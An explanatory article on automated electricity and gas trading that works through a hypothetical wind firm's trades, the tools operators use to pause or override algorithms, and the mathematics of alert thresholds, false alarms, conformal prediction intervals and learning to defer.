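# When people step in: human intervention in automated energy trading

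## What is automated energy trading, and what do its operators do?

Automated energy trading is the buying and selling of electricity and gas by software that sets the price, volume and timing of orders with little or no human involvement. Power producers, suppliers, battery owners and firms that own no plant use it, mostly in short-term markets where prices move within minutes. ACER (2026), the EU agency that coordinates national energy regulators, says the programs execute trades from pre-defined instructions, often at speeds and volumes beyond human capacity. People still choose the software, set its limits and watch it run. The system's operator is the person who supervises the algorithm and can pause or override it. The grid operator, by contrast, is the company that runs the transmission network and balances supply and demand.

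### One hour of electricity, from futures to settlement

This example concerns the electricity for a single hour, 18:00 to 19:00 on a Wednesday, and a firm that sells the output of wind farms with a combined capacity of 100 megawatts (MW). The firm and its figures are hypothetical.

The firm could sell part of its expected output months or years ahead as futures, which are contracts that fix a price now for delivery later. Most trading volume is in derivatives such as these. EEX Group (2026), which includes the power exchange EPEX SPOT, counted 9,330 terawatt-hours of European power derivatives in 2025, compared with 676 in EPEX SPOT's day-ahead markets and 241 in its intraday markets. The same energy can be traded many times as a future, so the derivatives figure does not represent separate deliveries. Intraday volume grew 13% in a year, while day-ahead volume grew 3%.

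The firm in the illustration can't know in spring how hard the wind will blow on a Wednesday in November, so it waits for the day-ahead auction, which sets electricity prices for each period of the next day. The order book closes at 12:00 on Tuesday, and results appear from 12:57 (EPEX SPOT, 2024). Bidders do not see one another's orders. The auction set hourly prices until autumn 2025, when it moved to quarter-hour blocks because wind and solar output sometimes plunges within minutes (Energy Connects, *European Power Gets Biggest Shakeup in Years With 15-Minute Trades*). The firm's hour therefore now has four prices, which the illustration treats as equal. The forecast on Tuesday morning is 60 MW, and the firm sells 60 megawatt-hours (MWh) at €80 each.

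The intraday market, in which firms adjust their positions between the auction and delivery, opens in Germany at 15:00 on Tuesday, according to EPEX SPOT. Its continuous part matches two orders as soon as they are compatible. Trading in Germany closes 30 minutes before delivery, or five minutes before for trades within one control area, according to SMARD, the network regulator's market-data site. Two hours before delivery, a new forecast puts output at 45 MW. The firm has sold 15 MWh that it will not have, so it buys them back at €100.

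When the hour arrives, the turbines produce only 40 MW. The grid operator covers the missing 5 MWh from reserves and afterwards charges the firm the imbalance price, which a firm pays or receives for the difference between what it traded and what it delivered or used. Agora Energiewende's *Sequence of market-based transactions in the German power market* describes the charge as an incentive for firms to keep their trades in line with physical reality. Suppose the price is €160.

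| Stage | Volume | Price per MWh | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead sale | 60 MWh | €80 | +€4,800 |
| Intraday purchase | 15 MWh | €100 | −€1,500 |
| Imbalance settlement | 5 MWh | €160 | −€800 |
| Left for the firm | 40 MWh delivered | | €2,500 |

The €800 overstates the cost of the imbalance, because the firm would have paid €500 to buy the same 5 MWh intraday. The imbalance itself cost the remaining €300, which is the missing volume times the gap between the imbalance price and the intraday price, 5 × (160 − 100). If the grid has a surplus in that hour, the imbalance price may fall below the intraday price, and a firm that is short then pays less than it would have intraday. The firm usually learns only afterwards which price was higher.

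### Why electricity differs from shares

The wind firm can't wait for a better price as a shareholder can, because its contract expires at 18:00 whether or not it has finished trading. Montel's *Algorithmic power trading explained* (2026) traces most of the differences between power and financial markets to physics. Storage is limited and costly, so supply and demand must match continuously, and when an outage or a forecast error upsets the match, prices jump instead of drifting. Trading is also split across regions and delivery periods. In the Netherlands alone, one delivery day has 168 intraday products (24 hours, 48 half-hours and 96 quarter-hours), according to the Dutch regulator ACM's *Algorithmic Trading in Wholesale Energy Markets* (2024). The price for one quarter-hour may rest on only a handful of orders, even if many traders have tested the price for the quarter-hour before it.

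Prices can also fall below zero, so a negative number in a price feed may be correct. When sunshine or wind produces more power than consumers want and some plants are expensive to switch off, sellers pay buyers to take it. This is now routine in parts of Europe. Record solar output led to repeated surpluses in the second quarter of 2026, and the news report *Spain and Portugal record Europe's highest number of hours with negative electricity prices* (2026) ranked the two countries first.

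The gas network tolerates some imbalance, and firms have until the end of the day to balance their positions, as ACM explains. People therefore have more time to think than in power trading, which is one reason software took over gas trading later.

### From a weather update to an order

The purchase of the 15 MWh begins with data feeds of weather forecasts, turbine readings, exchange prices and notices from grid operators. A complex algorithm can take in hundreds of inputs. A forecasting model turns these inputs into an expected output for each quarter-hour, and often an expected price. According to Montel, many intraday strategies respond to the change in a forecast rather than its level. The market has had since Tuesday to adjust to the 60 MW forecast, but the drop to 45 MW is new. Forecasts for other wind farms in the region have probably dropped too, which is why the firm in the illustration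 buys at €100 what it sold at €80.

The next step is to convert the forecast into a target position. An optimiser does this by searching for the most profitable schedule that the prices, the forecast and the plant's physical limits allow. For a wind farm this is nearly trivial (buy 15 MWh, now or a little later). Batteries are harder to schedule because energy sold at 18:00 is no longer available at 20:00. A common approach, the rolling intrinsic method, solves the schedule again whenever prices move and trades if the new schedule earns more than the old one. *Rolling intrinsic for battery valuation in day-ahead and intraday markets* (2025) cites studies in which this method, using individual transactions, captured trading opportunities more accurately than simplified models that relied on index prices. A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions, produced by training, that the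 software applies without searching for a schedule.

An execution algorithm then trades the 15 MWh. A single large order could use up several price levels in the order book, so the software splits it into smaller orders over time, often trading more when others trade more. Several firms told ACM that they also cap their share of total market volume.

Before an order leaves the firm, software checks it against risk limits. Of the 15 firms in the Dutch survey that use or develop algorithms, 14 cap the volume of a single order, 14 limit the position that a strategy may build up and 12 cap the number of messages it may send. These checks should stop an erroneous order, one whose price or volume its sender did not intend, such as an order for 1,500 MWh instead of 15. But ACM, the regulator, warns that a limit set too wide will not stop such orders, and a size check will not catch an order for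 15 MWh based on a wrong forecast. Only about a fifth of the firms approached replied to the survey, and ACM did not check whether the controls they described worked.

### Rules, models and learned policies

Several kinds of software can make the decision in the middle of this chain. With fixed rules, a person writes the whole instruction in advance, such as "buy up to 15 MWh at no more than €120". In a slightly more flexible version, the person writes the form of the rule and the software updates the numbers. Statistical models, including machine learning, estimate relationships from past data and typically supply a forecast of output, demand or price, which a rule or an optimiser then uses. Reinforcement learning software learns the trading decision itself by trial and error, usually in a simulated market, from the reward each action brings. A language-model agent would read text such as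 outage notices or news, plan a response and carry it out with whatever trading tools its owner connects.

Power trading desks routinely use rules, optimisers and forecasting models. In June 2026 Montel said that algorithms are often deeply integrated into intraday trading, but mainly aid execution and analysis in forward markets, where trades are larger and liquidity is thinner. Live optimisation of batteries is also well documented. The Energyst's *GridBeyond launches commercial optimisation of 29.7MW battery portfolio in ERCOT* reports that an AI-driven system runs three batteries in the Texas day-ahead and real-time markets, under market rules that took effect in December 2025. The trading company Centrica Energy, in *Why AI-driven optimisation is critical to the bankability of large-scale BESS*, argues that manual decisions alone cannot reliably manage large batteries, but adds that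 its software does not replace traders. Centrica Energy has a commercial interest in this argument, but the division of work it describes is consistent with what the Dutch firms reported. The firms surveyed used machine learning mainly to generate trading signals. Some also used it, or were developing it, for algorithms that decide on power orders themselves, but none reported this for gas.

Reinforcement learning has a large research literature but a much smaller public record of live use. *Feature-driven reinforcement learning for photovoltaic in continuous intraday trading* (2025) reviews work that began with battery arbitrage and moved on to continuous intraday trading, including one study that reported strong performance for a battery on EPEX SPOT. In *Algorithmic Trading of Real-time Electricity with Machine Learning*, Ganesh and Bunn (2024) built an experimental imbalance market and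 trained agents for a battery, a gas generator and a trader with no plant. Miskiw, Ludwig and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning with an optimiser and a rolling intrinsic algorithm for batteries that bid in several markets, and found that coordinating those bids well remains difficult. None of this work shows that a trading desk runs such an agent with its own money.

Jürgen Mayerhofer, head of the Austrian trading company enspired, told S&P Global (2023) that true AI converts forecasts and prices into trades with no human decision in between. He also acknowledged that marketing language sometimes obscures what "AI-powered" means. His own company's page, *The perks of automated power trading*, is unclear in this way. It describes the most advanced stage as AI-based algorithms that use fixed rules and run experiments in simulated environments, which sounds like reinforcement learning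 but could be several other things.

There is even less evidence about language-model agents. Montel does not mention them, and the S&P Global article mentions language models only to raise the concern that they can generate false information. Little can be concluded from this, because S&P Global's reporters asked many listed European utilities about AI in their trading and none would give details.

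### How much trading is automated

Automated trades made up 44% of the volume at EPEX SPOT in 2020 and 70% in 2024, according to published analyses cited in ACER's *REMIT Quarterly* (2026). (REMIT is the EU regulation against abuse in wholesale energy markets.) Other counts agree reasonably well, allowing for differences in what they measure. EPEX SPOT told S&P Global that 56% of its continuous volume in 2022 came from tools connected through APIs, the interfaces that let programs exchange data. S&P Global's *Power markets boost algorithmic trading amid changing sector dynamics* (2023) also gives a figure of 83%, but for orders rather than volume. Software submits, amends and cancels many orders for each trade it makes, and the ratio of orders to trades in intraday electricity has climbed fairly steadily since 2016. Market participants quoted in FIA's *Power markets come of age* estimate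 that algorithms account for about 50% of continuous intraday trading across Europe, and up to 73% on EPEX SPOT in Germany. The API figures probably overstate how much trading happens without a human decision, since a program may just forward an order that a person has chosen.

By contrast, ACER found that only 671 of the 21,169 firms registered under REMIT, or 3%, had declared by early 2026 that they engage in algorithmic trading, as the revised regulation requires. The agency contrasts this figure with what its own market surveillance observes. But the 3% overstates the gap, because most registered firms do not trade on organised marketplaces in a given quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, 2,812 did so, and 1,655 traded intraday electricity. If every firm that made a declaration was also active, the 671 would amount to 24% of all active firms, or at most 41% of those in intraday electricity.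 A few hundred large firms could also account for most of a 70% share of volume. Some firms have very likely not declared their algorithmic trading, but these figures don't show how many.

### Approving, supervising, being on call

The operator's job depends on the step at which a person has to act. In the most hands-on arrangement, software proposes each order and a person approves it. One firm told ACM that its signal generator, an algorithm that suggests trades without placing them, sends the trader a request for a certain volume and strategy, and that both the trader and the person responsible for the generator check the values. Having two people check every request is a strong safeguard for a few large trades. With 168 products a day and a new weather forecast every few hours, it would take more staff than most desks could pay for.

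More commonly, the software trades and a person supervises it with the power to stop it. Tim Kummerfeld works at Danske Commodities, a Danish trading house that went from manual to nearly fully automated intraday trading in about five years. Speaking to S&P Global, he compared traders to "pilots steering the plane" who form a view of the market and direct the algorithms that act on it. Twelve of the 15 firms in the Dutch survey require a trader to monitor the algorithm's orders at all times, and one firm trades by algorithm only during office hours for that reason. Firms respond differently when conditions shift. At one, the trader stops the algorithm and may carry on by hand. At another, the trader considers changing its inputs. A third firm's software notifies the trader when it reaches a preset limit, and the trader must click to let it continue. None of the firms interviewed had a list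 of situations that call for intervention. Their traders use their judgement, for example by comparing actual with expected volume.

An operator on call does not watch trading until an alert arrives, which is an automatic message that a monitored value has crossed a limit or looks abnormal. Night trading encourages firms to work this way. One firm told ACM that it automates its overnight monitoring by checking the algorithm against a band around an estimated fair price. Another uses software that stops trading when nobody has touched it for too long. A later document check, published as ACM's *Energy traders reduce risks of algorithmic trading, but additional improvements are needed*, found that some firms use automated checks to look for irregular trading, while others check by hand and only occasionally. Because an operator on call sees only the problems that trigger an alert, the quality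 of the alerts matters more than anything else in the system.

Operators in every role use three controls. Pausing an algorithm stops it from sending new orders but leaves its positions open. Overriding it replaces its decision with a person's, for example by buying all 15 MWh at once when the software would have spread the purchase over an hour. A kill switch immediately cancels all unexecuted orders and blocks new ones. Fourteen of the 15 surveyed firms have one. The cancellation function has a legal model in the rules for financial investment firms, where the chapter *Resilience of trading systems* requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, as an emergency measure. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities regulator, confirms that this requirement covers orders on any or all trading venues.

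A kill switch does not undo a completed trade. If the wind firm's operator presses it two hours before delivery, before any of the 15 MWh has been bought back, the firm still owes 60 MWh at 18:00 and expects to produce only 45. Someone then has to buy the difference by hand, or the firm pays the imbalance price on it.

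## How does a system decide to alert a person?

Someone has to choose the limits that trigger alerts, whether on a data feed, a forecast or a position. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), which studies checks on sensor networks, scores each method by how often it raises an alarm on a healthy sensor, how often it misses a faulty one, and how long it takes to raise an alarm after a fault begins. A tighter limit usually detects more faults, and detects them sooner, but also causes more false alarms.

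### Checks on the data

The hypothetical wind firm has 100 MW of turbines, and its forecast fell from 60 MW to 45 MW. The limits used here to illustrate the usual checks are invented.

The simplest check measures the age of a data feed, which is the current time minus the time stamp of the last data point. The software sends an alert if that age passes a limit, say 20 minutes for a forecast that should arrive every 15. This catches a dead connection but misses a supplier that keeps resending an old forecast with a new time stamp. A second check counts identical values in a row, but it needs exceptions because a solar farm correctly reports zero all night.

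A range check requires each value to fall between a lower and an upper limit, and often also limits the change from one value to the next. If the firm's turbines appear to produce 45,000 MW, the feed has probably switched to kilowatts, and an upper limit of 100 MW catches the error. The same limit misses a switch from megawatts to megawatt-hours per quarter-hour, because an output of 45 MW yields 11.25 MWh in 15 minutes, and 11.25 MW is also a plausible output. Checking the unit label helps only if the supplier updated it.

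Range limits work better for turbines than for prices. Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, report that the highest hourly price in Great Britain's day-ahead auction rose from £260 per MWh in 2023 to £430 in 2024 and £620 in 2025, while the median varied by about £18. A ceiling set at the 2023 maximum would have flagged genuine prices in both later years. A floor of zero would also have flagged genuine prices, since the lowest in the three years was −£75.70.

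With two sources, the software can test whether |x_A − x_B| exceeds a limit. This catches the quarter-hour error that the range check missed, because 45 and 11.25 are far apart. It doesn't show which source is wrong, so the operator still has to find out. The test also fails when the sources share a fault. Two forecast suppliers may use the same weather model, or both feeds may pass through the same faulty time-zone conversion.

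### Checks on the forecasts

Every value in a feed can pass these checks while the forecast built on them goes wrong. A common test therefore looks at the forecast error, eₜ, which is forecast minus outcome. The z-score expresses it in standard deviations:

zₜ = (eₜ − m) / s

Here m is the average of past errors and s is their standard deviation. If m is zero and s is 8 MW, a shortfall of 15 MW gives a z-score of 1.9, and a shortfall of 30 MW gives 3.75. With the usual limit of 3, only the larger one triggers an alert. If errors followed the bell curve exactly, 0.27% of checks on a forecast that is working normally would still exceed the limit in one direction or the other. Errors in electricity forecasts tend to include more extreme values than the bell curve, so the true figure is probably higher.

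The z-score judges each error alone, which makes it blind to modest errors that all point the same way, such as the shortfall when ice forms on turbine blades. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) adds them up:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with an alert when Sₜ > h

The allowance k keeps ordinary errors from building up in the sum, and a second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects surpluses. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, if output falls short by one standard deviation every quarter-hour, the sum grows by 0.5 each time and passes 5 at the eleventh, after two and three-quarter hours. The z-score would stay at 1 throughout. But errors that grow in both directions can cancel out in the sum, and weather forecasts often stay wrong in the same direction for hours, which pushes the sum up even when nothing has broken. Neither test can be run until the outcome is known.

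A test for a changed input distribution doesn't have to wait for outcomes, but it needs many inputs. One version, the population stability index, sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin recently (pᵢ) with the share in a reference period (qᵢ):

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Suppose the wind forecast exceeded 80 MW in 10% of hours last year and in 30% of hours this week. With two bins, the index is 0.2 × ln 3 + (−0.2) × ln(0.7/0.9), or about 0.27, so a limit of 0.25 would trigger an alert. Each value was within range, but the model is working in conditions it rarely saw in training. An ordinary windy week will also trigger an alert. The test can't detect a change in how prices respond to the inputs, which a new market rule can cause while the wind forecasts look unchanged.

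### Limits on the algorithm's own actions

The remaining checks detect the effects of a fault, whatever its cause. They cap the absolute size of a position, the loss since the start of the day, and the number of orders in a short period, such as the last minute. ACM found caps of this kind at most of the Dutch firms it surveyed. They are valuable because they can catch faults nobody thought of, including errors in the algorithm itself.

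Limits trigger late, since a loss limit of €5,000 works only once the firm has lost €5,000. Some also depend on the same data as the algorithm. The wind firm's position is what it has sold minus what it expects to produce. If the forecast feed freezes at 60 MW, the screen shows a position of zero while the firm is actually 15 MWh short. A cap on order rate uses neither forecasts nor prices, so most data faults don't affect it, but it won't catch an algorithm that makes bad trades slowly.

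### Nineteen false alerts a day

Firms run such checks on many series at once, and the number of checks turns out to matter more than the quality of any one of them. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a firm checks 200 data series every 15 minutes. That makes 200 × 96 = 19,200 checks a day. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the operator receives about 19 false alerts a day. Real faults are rare, say one in ten days, and the checks catch every one. Over ten days the operator sees 192 false alerts and one real one, so the chance that a given alert is real is

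1 / (1 + 192) ≈ 0.5%

An operator who assumed every alert was false would be right 99.5% of the time. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 192,000 checks for even half the alerts to be real. The z-score limit of 3 would instead raise the rate to 0.27%, producing 52 false alerts a day.

*Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026) converts false-alarm rates into daily counts for an industrial plant. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a 0.1% false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day and a 1% rate means about 29. A detector that decides less often raises fewer false alarms at the same rate. An operator can therefore learn very little from a percentage alone, and alerts per day is the better unit.

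A method can look effective until the number of false positives is limited. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated the security logs of a large computing company and hid attacks in them. Simple rules that matched single events against known bad patterns found 73% of the attacks, with 4,640 false positives a day. When analysts set a limit of 100 false positives a day, the same rules found 1%. Canale mostly compares methods at a limit of ten.

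### What a quieter system costs

A persistence rule is the easiest way to cut the nineteen false alarms a day. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), a study of warnings about business processes, defines a version in which the alarm fires only if the estimated risk stays above the threshold for a set number of consecutive events. False alarms aren't independent, because whatever disturbed one reading often still affects the next, so the table assumes that three in ten persist at each further check. If they were independent, two in a row would occur with probability 0.001², or about once every 52 days.

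| Rule (illustration) | False alerts a day | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at once | 19.2 | none |
| Two checks in a row | 5.8 | 15 minutes |
| Three checks in a row | 1.7 | 30 minutes |

The delay adds to the wait for the first check, which can be 15 minutes. If a feed fails an hour before delivery, a three-check rule may not produce an alert until 15 minutes before delivery. In Germany, trading beyond the firm's own control area has closed by then. A fault that clears within 15 minutes may never produce an alert.

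Tests elsewhere show that stricter alert rules reduce false alarms but can miss real changes. In intensive care, according to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a 14-second delay halved false alarms and a 19-second delay cut alarms by 67%. *Output-Only Identification and Spectral Monitoring of Coupled Feedback Networks* (2026) monitored 20 simulated connections through 151 overlapping time windows. Even with a fairly strict threshold for each test, a false alarm occurred in 90% of the runs in which nothing happened. Raising the threshold and requiring signals to persist for longer cut that to 10%, but the strictest setting missed 18 of 40 real changes, while the loosest missed none. Hospital monitors sample many times a minute, so a delay of a few seconds filters out a lot of noise. With a feed that updates every 15 minutes,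 waiting for even one more reading delays the alert by 15 minutes.

A deadband keeps an alert from repeatedly starting and clearing when a value hovers around its limit. For example, an alert that starts when output is 15 MW below forecast might clear only once the gap is under 12 MW. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) cites research in which delays, combined with other changes to the settings, cut operators' alarm load by 45% to 90%. Siemens sells alarm software, and the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the delays.

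Grouping alarms reduces the number of alerts a single fault produces. SINTEF's *Principles for alarm systems design* distinguishes basic alarms, each about a single measurement or piece of equipment, from aggregated alarms, which combine several to describe a whole system. If 30 turbine feeds pass through one gateway and the gateway fails, the operator needs one alert, not 30. Grouping doesn't help with 19 unrelated false alarms, but for those, software can require two different signals to agree. In Canale's system, each signal has a weight w between 0 and 1 and raises the risk r of the person or device it concerns by the rule r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w). Signals of 0.4 and 0.5 together give 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the alert threshold, and the risk halves every six hours without new signals. When the software also spread risk between linked people, devices and services, it found 81% of complex attacks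 within ten false positives a day, up from 62% with the same signals. The drawback of requiring agreement is that a fault visible in only one series may go unreported because no second signal arrives.

Severity levels determine which alerts interrupt someone, without changing the total number. Siemens recommends setting priority by the consequence and the time left to respond. For a trading firm, a missing forecast should therefore rank higher two hours before delivery than twenty hours before. If 5% of the 19 daily alerts are high priority, about one a day interrupts the operator and the rest go to a list. If the software ranks a real fault too low, the alert stays on the list until someone reads it, perhaps the next morning.

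### What industry considers a manageable load

Control rooms in refineries and power stations faced this problem decades ago. The usual targets come from EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard whose international counterpart is IEC 62682. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) puts their common target at about one alarm per ten minutes for each operator console. The reasoning is that an operator needs roughly ten minutes to assess an alarm, act and see the effect. In the ISA-18.2 figures that Siemens reproduces, an average of six alarms an hour is very likely acceptable and 12 is the most a person can manage. Under the same figures, no ten-minute period should have more than ten alarms, and about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. These figures predate the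 fourth edition of EEMUA 191, EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024).

Plants have often missed the targets by a wide margin. The Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's target of 144 alarms a day with an average of 2,000 in the power industry. But about a third of the 37 consoles in *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005), a study of refineries and petrochemical plants, met the target in normal operation.

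By this measure, the trading firm's 19 false alerts a day look manageable. That is one every 75 minutes, far below 144 a day, but 192 of every 193 alerts are wrong. The load targets alone don't rule this out, because they limit the number of alarms regardless of how many are justified. Elsewhere, ISA-18.2 defines an alarm as a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response, so a signal that calls for no response shouldn't be an alarm. HSE, the British safety regulator, puts the same principle into practical terms in *Why is alarm management an issue?*, which states that every alarm needs a defined response and that the operator needs enough time to carry it out.

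The targets are also based on someone sitting at a console. An operator on call at night would get no sleep with an alarm every ten minutes, and very little with one every 75 minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its benchmarks are for process plants with central control rooms and that other industries must calibrate their own.

### AI that sorts alerts first

In some recent systems, a language model reviews the alerts raised by the checks before they reach a person. Most of the research comes from computer security, where analysts face far more alerts than they can read. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, divides the task into filtering alerts and ranking those that remain. Earlier software learned from analysts' past decisions which alerts to close, but *CORTEX* (2025) notes that purely statistical models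 of this kind can fail on new patterns and need large, well-kept histories. Newer agents look for evidence themselves. In the test environment of *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), an agent starts with one alert and searches live security logs before closing or escalating it.

In Canale, language models used as such a filter removed 90% of the false positives they saw but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks. Applied to the illustration, those rates would cut 19 false alerts a day to about two. Over 100 days with ten real faults, the filter would pass on 192 false alerts and six or seven real ones, and dismiss the other three or four real ones. The share of alerts that were real would rise from 0.5% to about 3%. The filter is not worth using if one missed fault can cost more than a year of interruptions.

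People reviewing alerts also dismiss some real cases. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) modelled a team whose analysts judge 90% of real attacks correctly. When the analysts reviewed all alerts instead of 12% of them, the probability of a false alarm leading to action fell from 0.126 to 0.007, but the detection rate also fell, from 0.971 to 0.885. These results follow from the assumed 90%, so they illustrate the trade-off but don't measure how real analysts perform.

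Canale got much better results by restricting what the model could decide. Fixed rules sent every high-risk alert to the analysts, and the model could close other alerts only if its stated confidence was at least 0.9. With Google's Gemini 4 as the model, the complete system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false positives a day, and the model did not close alerts for any of the 25 attacks left to it. In three fresh simulations, it closed alerts for four attacks. More training did not reliably help. After reinforcement learning, a small model closed between 43% and 86% of the alerts about attacks of a type it had not seen, compared with 36% before. The complete system's detection rate fell to 17% on attack types not used to tune it, which suggests that much of its performance depended on knowing roughly what to look for. None of these tests used trading alerts.

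### Prediction intervals and conformal prediction

All the checks so far are external to the model. A forecasting model can also trigger an alert if it measures its own uncertainty, usually with a prediction interval, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability such as 90%. Software can alert the operator before the outcome is known if the range is too wide to trade on, or afterwards if the outcome falls outside it. The share of outcomes that fall inside the range is called its coverage. Width matters as well as coverage, because a range from −€500 to €4,000 would have very high coverage but be useless for trading.

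Conformal prediction sets the range from the model's own recent errors. Its simplest form works as follows, with invented figures:

1. Fit the price model on older data and hold back the 99 most recent prices.
2. Forecast each of those 99 prices and record the absolute error, |actual − forecast|.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest. For 90% coverage, take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is €22.
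4. Forecast the next price and add and subtract €22. A forecast of €80 gives a range of €58 to €102.
5. Alert the operator if any price in that range would take the firm past its loss limit, or if the actual price later falls outside the range.

The guarantee behind step 3 assumes that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that they all come from the same conditions and are in no particular order. It holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve or the model is inaccurate. Among the 99 old errors and the next one, the next error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

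If the market changes and volatility doubles, the new error no longer has an equal chance of taking every rank, because it is probably larger than most of the old ones. Suppose the software's 90% range is ±€22, and 60% of the old errors were below €11. Once every error is twice as large, that range covers only 60% of outcomes, but the software still labels it 90%. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) found this kind of failure when predicting electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. Standard conformal ranges covered too few outcomes for a long stretch in the middle of the period, then recovered. For comparison, the study also tested the methods on the same data in random order, which restores exchangeability.

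One fix is to give recent errors more weight. *Distribution Free Prediction Sets for Node Classification* (2022) restates the resulting bound, in which the loss of coverage depends on how much the data's distribution would change if the new observation were swapped with an old one. The swap changes little in a calm market, but on the day the market changes abruptly it changes so much that the bound guarantees almost no coverage.

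*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) instead adjusts the target error rate after each outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

α is the intended error rate, errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.009, which widens the next range, and each hit raises it by 0.001. One miss and nine hits leave αₜ unchanged. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) points out that an early guarantee on how well this method tracks a changing market required, among other things, knowing the size of the shift in advance and never refitting the model. The paper's own method drops those assumptions. A rule that adjusts after misses still can't widen the range until the first miss has happened.

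### A test on British prices

Agrawal and O'Sullivan tried this on every hour of the British day-ahead auction in 2025. They used a neural network to forecast a lower and an upper price for each hour, then adjusted both bounds using the errors from the previous 60 days. They compared the result with two other methods. One was a quantile regression forest, a collection of decision trees that builds its range from past prices in similar conditions. The other was a weighted combination of three models, including the network and the forest.

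| Method | Coverage, all hours | Average width (£/MWh) | Coverage above £200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.895 | 32.5 | 0.12 |
| Neural network with rolling conformal correction | 0.900 | 34.1 | 0.19 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.917 | 36.6 | 0.71 |
| Combination of three models | 0.900 | 32.8 | 0.65 |

The conformal correction achieved exactly its 90% target but still missed 42 of the 52 hours in which the price exceeded £200. A 90% range may miss 10% of hours, or 876 in the year, so it could miss all 52 spikes and still be perfectly calibrated. The correction moves every hour's upper bound by the same amount, so it provides no information about which hours are dangerous. The forest provides some information because its data still include spikes from the past year, but it can't forecast a price higher than any in those data.

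Even a good forecast will look bad when judged only on hours selected for their extreme prices, and 52 hours is a small sample. But the combination covered 34 of those hours with ranges that were slightly narrower on average than the corrected network's, so better warning was possible in the same market. The 90% coverage stated to an operator is an average over mostly quiet hours, so coverage in extreme hours needs to be tested separately.

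O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Electricity Price Forecasting*, are more positive about using conformal methods in the Irish day-ahead and balancing markets. They averaged the price ranges from two conformal methods designed for time series with those from quantile regression, and the combination improved returns in a simulation of battery trading. In the day-ahead market, it scored only slightly better than the best single conformal method, 38.37 against 38.43 on a measure that penalises both wide ranges and prices that fall outside them. They also acknowledge that conformal methods are sensitive to structural breaks and need a lot of calibration data.

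### Learning to defer

A wide range shows that the model is unsure. It doesn't show that a person would do any better, and waking a trader who is equally unsure gains nothing. Learning to defer makes the comparison explicit. In the version set out by Montreuil, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models*, the cost of using forecaster k is its squared error plus a fee for asking:

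Cₖ = (hₖ − y)² + βₖ

Here hₖ is the forecast, y the outcome and βₖ the fee, which is zero for the system's own model. The system consults an expert if the expert's expected cost is lower than the model's. Suppose the model's expected squared error for the wind farm is 225, a typical miss of 15 MW, and the trader's is 100. With a fee of 80, the trader's expected cost is 180, so the system consults the trader. If the fee were 150, that cost would rise to 250 and the system would use its own forecast. The fee is hard to set in practice because someone has to express the burden of interrupting a trader, perhaps at 3 a.m., in squared megawatts.

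The comparison also shifts over time, because a forecaster that is reliable under ordinary demand may get worse when demand changes. During live use the system receives only the forecasts it requests, so its estimates of the other forecasters can become outdated. Montreuil and colleagues fit a model to past records of all the forecasters and allow for hidden changes of regime. Because the forecasters' errors are related, the system can use one forecast to update its estimates of the forecasters it didn't ask. On three real datasets the method had a lower cost than eight alternatives. Its theoretical guarantee holds only if the candidate models describe the data accurately, which is again unlikely in a new kind of market.

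In the standard formulation of deferral, the system uses the expert's answer unchanged. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) develops a method that learns to correct the answer before using it, which would suit a trader who reliably spots the direction of a forecast error but exaggerates its size. Montreuil and colleagues also assume that asking an expert has no effect on the quality of the forecasts. This is reasonable if the expert is another program, but less so if the expert is an operator who has already been called three times that night.

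## What happens when the data are wrong?

Trading software can handle many data faults (inputs that are missing, late or wrong although the market itself is normal) without human help. When a check on its data fails, it can replace the bad value or stop trading on it. The right response depends on how the fault looks to the operator, who sees a number on a screen and not the broken connection or mistyped setting behind it. The table sorts common faults by appearance and gives a typical response to each, though firms set these responses up differently.

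| Fault | How it looks from the desk | Automatic response | When a person is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | An empty field or a dead connection | Last valid value for a short time, then a second supplier | No good substitute arrives before the firm has to trade |
| Frozen | The same value repeats, perhaps with new time stamps | Treat the value as missing | The value could really be constant, as when turbines run at full output |
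| Late | Values arrive but describe an earlier time | Second supplier or a simpler forecast | The market closes soon, or conditions are changing fast |
| Wrong unit or sign | A jump by a factor such as 4 or 1,000, or a sale where the firm expected a purchase | Reject the value and place no new orders based on it | Before trading resumes |
| Wrong time stamp | A curve with the right shape, shifted by an hour or so | Reject the series and use a second supplier | The cause of the shift is unknown |
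| Plausible but false | Nothing looks wrong | None, unless another source disagrees | Sources disagree, or results slowly get worse |

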